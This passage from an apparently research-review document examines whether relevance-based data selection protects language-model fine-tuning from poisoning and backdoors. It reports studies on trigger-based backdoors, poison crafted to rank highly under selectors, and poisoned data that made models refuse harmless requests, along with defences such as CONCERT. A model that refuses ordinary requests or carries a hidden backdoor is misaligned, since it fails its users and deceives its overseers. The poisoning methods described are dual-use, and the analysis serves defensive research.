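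Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. A clean medical example at (0.9, 0.3, 0) has an inner product of 0.9 with the target and a length of √(0.81 + 0.09) ≈ 0.95. The target has length 1, so the cosine is 0.9 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95.

| Example | Vector | Cosine | Cutoff at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answer about insulin | (0.9, 0.3, 0) | 0.95 | keeps |
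| Abusive post about football | (0.1, 0, 1) | 0.10 | drops |
| Diabetes question with a trigger and an altered answer | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | keeps |

The filter removes the abusive post, as intended, because it is almost useless for the task. It keeps the triggered example because most of what a model learns from it is real medicine. The harmful part of the example lowers its score only by lengthening the gradient vector, and a harmless side effect of the same size would lower the score just as much.

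Raising the cutoff to 0.85 would remove this triggered example, but an attacker could write a milder one at (0.9, 0, 0.3). It would score 0.95, the same as the clean answer, because the cosine does not depend on which of the other axes the 0.3 lies along. Each milder example pushes the model half as far towards the harmful behaviour, so the attacker could plant twice as many. If such examples score higher than ordinary medical data, filtering can even increase the proportion of poisoned examples in the training data.

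The hospital could detect the harmful part if it had a second target vector for the harm. With (0, 0, 1) as that vector, the clean answer scores 0, the triggered example 0.6 and the abusive post nearly 1. Xia and colleagues mention the related possibility of replacing the target loss with another differentiable measure, such as one for toxicity. But this would be a harm filter, and the hospital could not build such a vector for a backdoor whose trigger and behaviour are both unknown.

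In real gradients, skill and harm do not lie on separate axes. A trigger that changes a few words may also alter the gradient of a long answer very little, because LESS averages over all the tokens in the answer. Xia and colleagues list this averaging as a limitation of the method for long texts.

### Pretraining data that hurts a later task

Before LESS, researchers working mainly on image recognition studied whether some pretraining data makes a model worse at a later task. Their experiments are relevant to the claim that unneeded data brings no benefit, although the researchers did not add poisoned data or measure harmful behaviour in any of the experiments described here.

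Chen and colleagues extended the influence function to cover both pretraining and fine-tuning. Their score estimates how a pretraining example shifts the parameters that the two stages share, and how that shift affects the loss after fine-tuning. It uses one inverse Hessian for each stage. In one experiment, they pretrained a small model to tell birds from frogs in the CIFAR-10 image dataset, then fine-tuned it on the other eight classes. The predicted and true effects of removing a pretraining image had a correlation of 0.62 when fine-tuning left the shared parameters fixed, and 0.40 when it updated them.

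Removing the 10% of pretraining images scored as most harmful raised accuracy only slightly, from 58.15% to 58.36%. Removing images at random as a control gave 58.08%. Chen and colleagues also found that pretraining data had less influence after more fine-tuning, with the average size of that influence falling from 0.22 to 0.15 when they tripled the fine-tuning examples and steps.

In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured influence by brute force instead of approximating it. They trained 7,540 models on random subsets of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and adapted each one to a new task. A class's influence is the average performance of the models trained on it minus the average of those trained without it. Removing the classes with the most negative influence raised accuracy from 81.16% to 83.64%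 on CIFAR-10 and from 83.41% to 87.59% on a set of pet photographs, but made no difference on flowers.

Keeping only the classes that a person would consider relevant did worse than using all of ImageNet on seven of the eight tasks tested. Accuracy at recognising cars fell from 39.55% to 21.71%. Part of the loss must come from having fewer photographs, but developers still have reason to doubt that a common-sense notion of relevance is enough.

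Relevant data can also do harm. The ImageNet class for sorrel horses was among the most helpful for CIFAR-10 overall, since CIFAR-10 includes horses, but it also made the model mistake a particular dog for a horse. Removing the class made that mistake less frequent. An average over the target set does not show this kind of harm. The hospital's average could likewise miss the harm from an example that improves most answers but makes a few worse.

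*Selectivity Drives Productivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster way to prune ImageNet that doesn't use gradients. Its label-mapping method shows the target images to a small model trained on ImageNet and counts how often the model predicts each ImageNet class. The developer then drops the classes with the lowest counts. Across eight tasks, this removed 40% to 80% of the classes with no loss of accuracy. For pet photographs, it removed 80%, compared with 20% for random pruning. At a pruning level of 60%, the whole process took 2.4 hours, compared with 5.4 hours for training on all of ImageNet and more than 500 hours for Jain and colleagues' approach.

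Those figures come from an older type of image network. With a vision transformer, which has the same basic design as a language model, accuracy held up when Zhang and colleagues removed 20% of the classes. When they removed 40%, accuracy held up on pets but fell by about one point on the two other tasks. They also found that a developer can prune less as the number of target tasks grows. A hospital that wants one model for patient questions, discharge letters and billing can therefore expect to keep more of its pool.

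All of these experiments trained new models on the pruned data, which the hospital cannot do. The hospital can still learn from them that unrelated data can either hurt or help a model, and that people are poor at guessing which.

### Computing the scores

Computing gradients for the pool took Xia and colleagues 48 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, and the projected gradients filled 17.7 gigabytes. Computing time grows in proportion to the pool, so 10 million similar examples would take about 74 days on the same processor. The hospital would compute the gradients only once per pool, because it can store the results. To choose data for a new task, it then computes gradients for a few target examples and compares them with the stored ones, and the comparison takes less than a minute.

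A smaller model can score training data for a larger one, but not reliably. Nayak and colleagues used two 135-million-parameter models to choose data for Llama 2 7B, which is about 50 times as large. The chosen data matched or beat random selection on every task, and sometimes beat data selected using Llama 2 7B itself. A third small model, Pythia-160M, did no better than random on several tasks. Xia and colleagues had similar trouble with the Pythia family. Llama 2 7B scored 48.7 on TydiQA when trained on data chosen by the smallest Pythia model, compared with 52.7 when trained on randomly selected data.

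Scoring examples with a small model adds another uncertainty for safety. An example that would implant a backdoor in the large model may have a quite different gradient in the small one, and these experiments measured only task performance.

Other methods reduce the computation itself. *ZOIF* (2026) estimates influence using only forward passes, which run an example through the model without computing a gradient. It also describes DataInf, which keeps some of the Hessian's information by approximating it one layer at a time in a form that is quick to invert.

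### What the target set leaves out

Target sets are often tiny. Those in Nayak and colleagues' experiments had between 8 and 81 examples. Their analysis shows why this matters, using a bound that in outline reads

error in use ≤ distance(selected data, target set) + distance(target set, real use) + training error + other terms

The distance measures how far one collection of examples would have to move to match another. Selection can shrink the first term of the bound but not the second. If the hospital's target set contains only adult patients, no scoring method will make up for the missing children. The proof assumes a form of loss that language models do not use, so the bound is a useful guide but is not guaranteed to hold for them.

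The same gap limits how well the filter can protect against backdoors. The target set contains no triggered questions, so its gradient carries no information about how the model should behave when a trigger appears.

Nayak and colleagues also divided the nearest tenth of the pool into ten finer bands and trained a model on 500 examples from each. LESS still ranked the bands well by their effect on the target loss, but the models' task scores differed little. The hospital could therefore choose examples within the nearest tenth on other grounds, such as whether it can identify who wrote them, and probably lose little performance.

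### Examples scored one at a time

LESS gives two identical examples the same high score, which implies that adding both will help twice as much as adding one. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely.

Heo and colleagues address the problem by adding a term for interactions. For a group of examples S, let u be the sum of their estimated parameter shifts, and let H_f be the curvature of the target loss. Then

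effect of adding S ≈ −(1/N) ∇loss(target)ᵀ u + (1/2N²) uᵀ H_f u

The first term is the usual sum of individual scores. The second grows when the examples push the model in the same direction. Suppose one example contributes −0.10 to the first term and +0.02 to the second, so the target loss falls by 0.08. Adding an exact duplicate doubles u, which doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The loss then falls by 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12, so the duplicate lowers it by only 0.04, half as much as the original.

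They compared selection methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the original LESS pool and again keeping 5%. These are averages over seven tests and five runs.

| Selection method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.00 |
| Influence function, examples scored singly | 57.31 |
| LESS | 61.17 |
| RDS+ (embeddings) | 61.09 |
| Influence function with interactions | 66.85 |

On this newer model, LESS did worse than random selection. The deficit comes from one test of algebra problems, on which LESS scored 8.82 and random selection scored 24.65. On the other six tests combined, LESS was half a point ahead. The plain influence function did worst, so including the Hessian does not by itself produce a better training set. In smaller experiments on images, Heo and colleagues found that selecting by single scores produced a training set dominated by a few classes and neglected the rest. A hospital using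 this method might similarly end up with thousands of near-identical questions about diabetes.

*Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) supports the focus on pairs. It measured the value of about 100 sets of three examples and found that individual effects and pairwise interactions together accounted for at least 90% of the variation in value.

Backdoors also result from the combined effect of many examples. No single poisoned example has to move the model far if a few hundred move it in the same direction. Heo and colleagues' interaction term penalises examples that resemble ones already selected, but it measures resemblance by the effect on the target loss. Poisoned examples that cover varied medical subjects and share only their trigger and its result would therefore incur little penalty. To penalise their common effect, the selection rule would need a separate limit on changes outside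 the task.

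## Which backdoor examples a relevance filter removes

A short trigger barely affects an example's relevance score, so the filter keeps or removes a poisoned example mostly based on the rest of its text, at least when the attacker has not tried to evade the filter.

### Off-task and on-task poison

If an attacker added a trigger to questions about football or travel, the hospital's filter would drop most of this off-task poison, but it would tend to keep on-task poison, such as questions about diabetes with the same trigger.

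Some on-task poison needs no special phrase because the task itself is the trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples of a different task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned poem mentioned something the attacker chose, such as a particular country or year. In the settings where the attack worked best, 11 of the 12 models mentioned it in more than 70% of their poems. The average over all models and settings was 38.8%.

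A relevance filter would probably drop those ten examples if the developer were building a translation model. It would probably rank them at the very top for a poetry model, because the clean data contained no examples of the poetry task. The examples posed little risk to the translation model, though, since the poisoned models mentioned the planted item in an average of only 0.47% of answers on tasks other than poetry.

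Because this kind of poison looks like normal task data, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) examines the fine-tuned model rather than the training data. The method finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most. It then searches the model's answers on those tasks for phrases that recur but never appear in the original model's answers.

### Whether a backdoor carries over to another task

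Removing off-task poison protects the hospital's medical answers only if that poison would have affected them. Experimental results are mixed on whether poison in one task affects answers in another, and they depend largely on how similar the tasks are.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained models on ten collections of text labelled for sentiment or toxicity. In five of the collections, they planted negative texts that mentioned James Bond and labelled them positive. On 13 other classification tasks, the models then mislabelled nearly all the negative texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. But these tasks closely resembled the poisoned ones, since they all involved judging whether a text was favourable or offensive. A relevance filter for detecting insults would probably have kept the film reviews too, including the poisoned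 ones.

Wan and colleagues also tried to make a model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. They spread 756 poisoned examples over varying numbers of training tasks and tested the model on tasks it had not trained on. With the poison in only two tasks, inserting the phrase lowered scores by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. With 18 poisoned tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs, and with 36 it ranged from 42.9 to 46.0. The backdoor generalized only when the poisoned examples covered many different tasks. A relevance filter could greatly weaken such an attack, because most of the poisoned tasks would have nothing to do with medicine.

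Poisoned reasoning can affect a wider range of tasks. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the written reasoning steps in a model's training data. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the data, made a 14-billion-parameter model noticeably more likely to recommend a particular VPN on unrelated tasks. When the goal was what the paper calls concept manipulation, the attack succeeded 22.0% of the time on unrelated tasks. In *ShadowCoT* (2025), a backdoor trained only on algebra problems worked on 33.1% of school mathematics questions. That attack also inserts modules into the model, so it is weaker evidence about poisoned data alone.

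In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) give the example whose training data least resembles the behavior it teaches. They instructed a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on these lists, mixed with ordinary number lists for other users. The second model learned to answer everyday questions in German when the prompt mentioned Michael, although its training data contained no German words. A hospital that filtered by text would probably discard lists of numbers, which here would remove the examples that create the backdoor.

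A relevance filter is therefore most useful against poisoned examples that have little in common with the task but still affect it. Where poisoning carries over more easily between similar tasks, the filter is most likely to keep the examples that are most likely to affect the hospital's answers.

### Counting the poison that survives

Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection*, use two measures of what a filter does to poison:

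survival rate = poisoned examples kept / poisoned examples in the pool

enrichment factor = poison's share of the kept data / poison's share of the pool

An enrichment factor above 1 means that poisoned examples make up a larger share of the data after filtering than before. Suppose the hospital's pool has 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, and the filter keeps 1,500.

| Survival rate | Poisoned examples kept | Share of the kept data | Enrichment factor |
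|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| 15% | 150 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 77.7% | 777 | 51.8% | 5.18 |

The middle row shows the average result of random selection. Keeping a random 15% of the pool keeps about 15% of the poison, so the poison's share of the data stays at 10%. The enrichment factor also equals the survival rate divided by the fraction of the pool kept, as in 5% / 15% = 0.33.

Even if the filter recognises medical text perfectly, the result depends heavily on which subjects contain the poisoned examples. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 examples are medical and the filter keeps 1,500 of these, without regard to triggers. If all the poisoned examples are in other subjects, none survive. If the attacker spread them evenly across subjects, 200 of the medical examples are poisoned and the filter keeps about 150 of them, which is no better than choosing examples at random. If all 1,000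 poisoned examples are medical, about 750 survive, and the enrichment factor is 5.

Ren and colleagues measured enrichment for poisoned examples that taught a model to refuse harmless requests and that nobody had adapted to the filter. The enrichment factor was 1.21 for IFD, a selector that favours difficult examples, and 0.27 for DEITA, which favours high quality. In the hospital's pool, those factors would leave about 180 and 40 poisoned examples. Neither selector measures relevance, but the gap shows how much the number of poisoned examples left from the same pool can depend on the scoring rule.

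### Why the count and the share both matter

A training set with a low enrichment factor can still be unsafe. If the hospital's pool and quota were ten times as large, with the same share of poison, a survival rate of 5% would leave 500 poisoned examples instead of 50, but the enrichment factor would still be 0.33.

A backdoor's success depends strongly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes, and they saw the same dependence on number when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. For their English-to-German backdoor, they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success was similar for models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

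The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they made up a large part of each batch (the group of examples processed in one training step). Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. If so, each of the 777 poisoned examples left in the table's last row might do slightly less damage than it would in a larger, cleaner training set, though there would be far more of them.

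Removing half of the poisoned examples may not be enough to disable a backdoor. Wan and colleagues planted 100 poisoned examples, then removed the training examples that the model predicted worst. This removed half of the poisoned examples and 6.3% of all the training data. After retraining, the model still mislabelled 35.2% of the texts containing the trigger.

The hospital also can't assume it is safe once the number of poisoned examples falls below some threshold. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and changed only which poisoned examples they used. Across three backdoors in Llama-3-8B, with at most nine poisoned examples per set, attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. In one experiment, a set of two poisoned examples had no effect, adding a third raised attack success to 33%,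 and adding a fourth raised it to 76%. Four copies of the most effective single example had no effect.

These experiments used small clean sets and 50 or 100 passes over the data, which makes a handful of examples unusually powerful. Still, they show that the survival rate alone doesn't measure the remaining danger, because two filters could each keep 50 poisoned examples and one set could be far more dangerous than the other.

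In attacks like Yang and colleagues' on vaccine advice, the damage grew with the poison's share of the data. But a filter that raises this share may also make the poison easier to notice, if someone looks and the poison is visible to a reader. A random sample of 100 examples from the kept data would contain, on average, about three poisoned ones in the table's first row and 52 in the last.

### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

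Clean data can strengthen a backdoor even when the number and choice of poisoned examples stay the same. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor did not work when they trained on the 5,000 poisoned number lists alone. As they added clean number lists, up to 100,000, the share of German answers to prompts mentioning Michael rose from 0% to 72.0%. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the extra training was not the cause.

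They propose a simple explanation. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes the change to the task, and the effect disappears in conversation, where there are no lists to continue. Clean lists without the name show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula:

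L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

L is the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value of q runs from 0, when the clean data is unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, when it comes from the same task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for the model to learn the behaviour from the task and from the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to about 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

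The experiments broadly agree with the formula. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model following an instruction to game a task's grading. The table shows how often the trained model gave harmful answers under the same instruction. Poisoned examples made up 20% of each mixed training set.

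| Clean data mixed with the poison | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Honest answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 6.0% |

Relevance filtering may strengthen a backdoor when the poisoned examples are on-task. If the hospital's filter keeps triggered diabetes questions along with clean medical questions and discards the unrelated data, the remaining mixture is close to the one that produced the strongest backdoors. This is an inference from Clarke and colleagues' results, since they did not test a filter. By the same reasoning, the filter should help when the poison is off-task. A few triggered football questions might survive, but most of the clean football questions would be gone, so the model would have less to contrast the triggered ones with.

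Clarke and colleagues' language experiments used two small models, and one of them learned the German backdoor even without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. Even so, a hospital cannot show that a suspicious batch of data is safe by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone and finding nothing wrong, because the backdoor may appear only when the batch is mixed with clean data.

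### Selecting informative examples instead

Some defences also train on a subset of the data but don't select it by relevance. One is ABCS, from *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026). A coreset is a subset that can train a model about as well as the whole dataset. ABCS is based on the idea that a model quickly becomes confident about poisoned images because the trigger is an easy shortcut to the answer. Images that the model stays uncertain about are therefore more likely to be clean, and the model can also learn more from them.

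ABCS measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible labels

Here p is the probability the model gives a label. With two labels, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 1, while 99% and 1% give about 0.08.

1. It trains a model on the whole poisoned dataset for 10 passes and uses the entropies to decide how many images to keep.
2. It trains for 40 more passes. After each one, it makes the model less confident about the images it already finds uncertain, which widens the gap between them and the poisoned ones. It then records every image's entropy.
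3. It averages the 40 recorded values for each image, keeps the images with the highest averages, and trains a new model on those alone.

Averaging matters because the entropy from any single pass is erratic. Late in training, the model becomes confident about clean images too, so the entropy gap between clean and backdoored images narrows.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, most of them with 5% of the images poisoned. ABCS kept about 55% of the images, and at most 0.54% of those were poisoned. For an attack that began with 5% poison, that corresponds to an enrichment factor of about 0.11 and a survival rate of about 6%. With ABCS, attack success averaged 1.84%, compared with at least 95% without a defence and 15.32% for the best of five earlier defences. Accuracy on clean images was 94.38%, versus 94.41% without a defence.

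These numbers are much better than anything the evidence supports for relevance filtering, but they do not apply to it. ABCS has no target set and selects images by how informative they are, regardless of subject. In the hospital's pool, a difficult question about contract law would be informative but irrelevant. A triggered diabetes question with a standard bad answer could be relevant but, once the model had learned the shortcut, uninformative. ABCS would then tend to drop it, while a relevance filter would tend to keep it.

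In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned texts were hard for the model to predict early in training, which is why removing the worst-predicted examples worked. Selecting by uncertainty, which keeps the hardest examples, might have kept much of that poison. To remove half the poison, Wan and colleagues had to discard 6.3% of the data when they scored it with a model trained for two passes, but 53.2% with one trained for six, because by then the model had learned the poison and predicted it well.

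The hospital would also have to adapt ABCS to long written answers, which have no short list of possible labels. Fifty passes of training before the main training would take a lot of compute for a large language model. On the image tasks, the whole procedure took about as long as ordinary training, partly because the final model trained on fewer images.

### Triggers that look like ordinary features

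Every filter of this kind assumes something about how poisoned data differs from clean data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that this is unavoidable, because without such an assumption a trigger can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature of the data.

In one experiment on ImageNet, researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs and left the labels correct. A model trained on these pictures became more likely to classify other things as cats when they had hats on. The pictures were plausible and the labels were true, so it is unclear what a detector should flag. In a second experiment, the researchers left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph made a model classify the photograph as a tennis ball, so the ball worked as a trigger even though no attacker had planted it.

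The hospital could face the same ambiguity. Suppose 200 questions in its pool mention one clinic, and all the answers recommend the same drug. The clinic's name might be a planted trigger, or the clinic might specialise in a disease for which that drug is the standard treatment. The relevance scores would be high either way.

Khaddaj and colleagues show that each family of defences fails when its assumption is false. Some defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate group in the model's internal representations, and an attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in. Others rely on the trigger being small, or on poison not helping the model on clean data. A relevance filter relies on poison belonging to other tasks. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning that adding one more example with the trigger changes the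 model's output on examples with the trigger more than doing the same with any other feature would. That assumption is at least directly related to whether the attack works.

The assumption that poisoned examples group separately from clean ones is especially doubtful for models that do several tasks. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) studied speech models that transcribe recordings and identify a speaker's emotion, age and gender. The trigger was the click of a typewriter. The models' internal representations grouped recordings primarily by task and secondarily by the backdoor, and poisoned recordings were not directly separable from clean ones. If text models behave similarly, an embedding filter will sort the hospital's pool by task and leave the triggered medical questions among the clean ones.

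### A direct test

No published experiment seems to have tested relevance filtering against backdoors directly. To do so, researchers would plant triggered examples in a mixed pool, keep only the data relevant to one task, fine-tune a model on that data and measure how often the attack succeeds. As a control, they would train a second model after removing the same number of examples at random.

Ren and colleagues come closest to testing relevance filters on backdoor examples. They pass poisoned data through several selectors, including LESS, and measure how the fine-tuned models behave. But the harms they study are refusals of harmless requests, false facts and insecure code, none of which depends on a hidden trigger.

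The control is essential because shrinking the data can defeat an attack by itself. In the hospital's pool, random removal cuts the poison from 1,000 examples to about 150. A backdoor that needs 250 would fail after either random removal or a relevance filter that leaves 150. Without the control, the hospital would credit the filter with a benefit that came from using less data. The number left by random removal also varies by chance. About 95% of random draws from this pool would leave between 129 and 171 poisoned examples, so a filter that left 140 would not be evidence that filtering by relevance removes more poison than random removal.

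Both models would need the same number of training passes, because more passes over a smaller dataset could undo the benefit of filtering it. Wan and colleagues' attack succeeded 21.4% of the time after two passes and 92.8% after ten. One random draw would not be enough, because attack success varied so much between poisoned sets of the same size in Muhamed and colleagues' experiments.

The test should also report results for on-task and off-task poisoned examples separately, and try the trigger in both medical and non-medical prompts. From a single average, readers could miss that a filter removes every triggered football question but keeps every triggered question about insulin.

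## Poisoned examples written to look relevant

A supplier who can estimate how a filter scores examples can write harmful ones that it ranks above ordinary data. This takes some skill, because a bluntly harmful example may score badly, and rewriting it to resemble good data may stop it from teaching the harmful behavior. Ren and colleagues measured what happens when the examples score well and still teach that behavior.

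### Three harms and six selectors

The candidate pool came from Alpaca-GPT4, a general-purpose collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4. Poisoned examples made up about 9 to 10% of the pool, and each selector kept the top 15%. The poisoned examples taught over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), false facts or insecure code. Two of the six selectors, LESS and BIDS, estimate an example's influence on a target. The other four score quality, difficulty or variety.

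LESS selected the over-refusal poison at a higher rate than clean data even before the poison was adapted. With Qwen2.5-7B, selection multiplied the poison's share of the data by 1.85 before adaptation and by 5.18 after it. With Llama-3-8B, the factors were 1.93 and 5.67. In the hospital's pool, a factor of 5.18 would let through 777 of the 1,000 poisoned examples and 723 of the 9,000 clean ones, so a poisoned example would be almost ten times as likely to pass as a clean one.

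Ren and colleagues then selected the same number of examples at random from the same adapted pool. The enrichment factor fell to 1.11, and the fine-tuned model refused 1% of harmless requests, compared with 19% after selection with LESS, so the developer would have been much safer using no filter.

Ren and colleagues don't say which target set they gave LESS, so it's unclear how directly their result applies to a relevance filter. The pool was general-purpose, and they describe the selectors as oriented towards utility, so the target set may have represented good instruction-following in general. If so, the experiment shows that a supplier can exploit a gradient score, but not how easily a supplier could exploit one tied to medicine. This offers the hospital little reassurance, because anyone who sells it medical data can guess what its target set looks like.

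### Why one selector keeps what another drops

No selector was safe or unsafe in general. The table shows enrichment factors for adapted poison when the selector kept 15% of the pool.

| Selector | Over-refusal | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 5.18 | 0.09 | – |
| IFD | above 1 | 3.63 | 0 |
| DEITA | below 1 | 3.59 | 6.67 |

The highest possible factor here is 1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.67, so DEITA kept every insecure-code example in the pool, while IFD kept none.

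Ren and colleagues explain the differences by looking only at the top of the ranking:

enrichment factor = S_p / (r × S_p + (1 − r) × S_c)

S_p is the poison's survival rate, S_c is the clean examples' survival rate, and r is the poison's share of the pool. The poison's average score doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose the cutoff is 80 out of 100 and a supplier submits 100 poisoned examples with an average score of 50. If they all score 50, none pass. If half score 10 and half score 90, 50 of them pass.

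For false facts, Ren and colleagues set the cutoff using only clean examples and counted the poisoned examples above it. These made up 62.4% of the poisoned examples for IFD and 59.6% for DEITA, but only 0.8% for LESS. Each selector scores examples on a different property, and a harmful example can have one of these properties but lack another. For instance, insecure code can be neat and well explained, which may be why DEITA, a quality score, ranked it so highly.

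These counts show where the selectors differ, but not which property of the text caused the difference. LESS did well on false facts, but all the selectors scored the same fixed pool, so the supplier can't have tailored the poison separately to each one. False facts written specifically for LESS might get past it more often.

A filter based on prediction error can also fail. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) applied Wan and colleagues' method to poison that teaches refusals. Discarding the 50% of the data that the model predicted worst removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random removal would. However, the model had trained for six passes over the data, by which point the method had also stopped working well for Wan and colleagues, so the failure may be due more to the timing than to the kind of harm.

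Several apparent precautions made the concentration worse in Ren and colleagues' tests:

- **A larger scoring model.** With IFD keeping the top 5%, enrichment of false facts rose from 2.84 to 7.04 as the scoring model grew.
- **A cleaner pool.** Reducing the poison from 10% to 0.5% of the pool raised the factor from 7.04 to 12.81. Poison would then make up about 6.4% of the kept data.
- **A stricter cutoff.** In the three vulnerable combinations they examined, the factor rose as the share of the pool kept fell from 40% to 10%.

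A stricter relevance cutoff still lowers the number of poisoned examples, but it removes a larger fraction of the clean data. This raises the poisoned share of the remaining data, which matters most for harms that depend on that share.

### Damage that capability tests missed

The poison greatly changed the behaviours it targeted in the fine-tuned models. After selection by IFD, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 94%. In the insecure-code experiment, three attacked models produced unsafe code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 tests, compared with none for clean models. False facts lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by 6.2 percentage points.

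Scores on ordinary capability tests hardly changed. In the code experiment, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, fell by an average of 0.41 points. In the false-facts experiment, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changed by about one point at most. HumanEval checks whether a program gives the right output, and a program that lets an attacker run commands on the server can still do that. Multiple-choice exams also give a model little chance to refuse a harmless request. The hospital's model could therefore get a normal score on a medical exam and still refuse to discuss doses with patients.

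As a further control, Ren and colleagues trained one model on 200 false-fact examples chosen by IFD and another on 200 drawn at random from the same poison, with identical clean data. Both scored 30.69% on TruthfulQA, compared with 36.21% for a clean model. In this single comparison, the poison that IFD selected was no more harmful per example than the random sample. The danger came from how much poison IFD selected, which a defence can reduce without recognising any harmful content.

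### CONCERT: auditing suppliers and requiring agreement

Ren and colleagues propose such a defence, called CONCERT. It needs neither labelled poisoned examples nor a detector for harmful content, and it has two parts.

The first part, an audit of suppliers, counts how many of each supplier's examples the selector kept and calculates how likely a count that high would be by chance. If a supplier provides 400 of the hospital's 10,000 examples and the selector keeps 15% overall, about 60 of that supplier's examples should be kept by chance. A count of 150 would be far outside the normal range, and the audit would flag the supplier. The calculation allows for the number of suppliers tested, since with enough suppliers, at least one will look unusual by chance. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the examples among suppliers 1,000 times, the audit flagged at least one supplier in 2.9 to 5.1% of trials.

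An honest supplier with unusually good data can also have its examples selected more often than chance would predict, so a flag is a reason for review, not proof of malice. False flags would be a serious problem with a relevance filter, because a medical publisher's examples should pass far more often than a cookery site's, and the audit would flag the publisher for supplying relevant data. The hospital would have to compare medical suppliers with one another.

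The audit is also less effective when an attacker uses several accounts. With the poison spread over six suppliers, the detection rate under the stricter of two statistical corrections was 28.5% for false facts and 17.25% for insecure code.

The second part needs no information about suppliers. CONCERT ranks the pool with the selector already in use and with a second selector, chosen because its ranking agrees least with the first. It scores each example by the worse of its two ranks and keeps the examples with the best scores. A poisoned answer in the top 1% for one selector but only the top 70% for the other would score 70%, so it would rank below an ordinary answer in the top 12% and the top 20%, which would score 20%.

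This rule guarantees that if the last example to get in has a combined rank of 30%, every example in the training set is in the top 30% for both selectors. It also returns exactly as many examples as the developer asks for. But it doesn't limit how much poison gets in, because poison that both selectors rank highly will pass.

The choice of partner therefore matters a great deal. DEITA and IFD each put about 60% of the false-fact poison above the cutoff, so requiring both to select an example might achieve little. CONCERT paired DEITA with AlpaGasus, which put none of that poison above its cutoff. Ren and colleagues confirmed that an arbitrary partner does not make the selection safe.

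| Measure | False facts | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment with DEITA alone | 3.59 | 6.67 |
| Enrichment with CONCERT | 0.67 | 0 |
| Reduction in harm after fine-tuning | 75% | 100% |
| Good clean examples retained by CONCERT | 96.2% | 89.5% |
| Good clean examples retained by the partner alone | 51.4% | 60.1% |

The last two rows show why a developer shouldn't simply switch to the safer selector. The partner alone would have discarded about half of the "good" examples, meaning clean ones that DEITA would have ranked highly. The code result held in all three training runs, while the false-facts result comes from one. At a 15% cutoff, a factor of 0.67 still lets about 10% of the poisoned examples through, or 100 of the 1,000 in the hospital's pool.

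CONCERT takes little computation. For a pool of 5,500 examples, AlpaGasus took 0.97 hours on one H100 processor, about 14 times as long as DEITA, which took 0.069 hours. Ren and colleagues put even the larger figure far below the computation for fine-tuning. A developer who hasn't settled on a partner method has to score the pool with every candidate.

They also tested an attacker who knows the combined rule and picks the poison that does best under it. For code, CONCERT still admitted none of the poison. For false facts, in a weaker pool, enrichment rose from 0.44 to 0.56, compared with 1.64 for the original selector. But this attacker could only choose among existing examples, and one who wrote new poison with both selectors in mind might do better.

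The defence results cover false facts and code, with DEITA as the original selector in both cases. They don't cover over-refusal or attacks on LESS, the combination most relevant to the hospital. Ren and colleagues also didn't test backdoors. Pairing a medical relevance filter with a selector that ignores subject matter is a reasonable way to apply their idea, but nobody has shown how much poison it would stop.

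### Poison that passed a judge of task alignment

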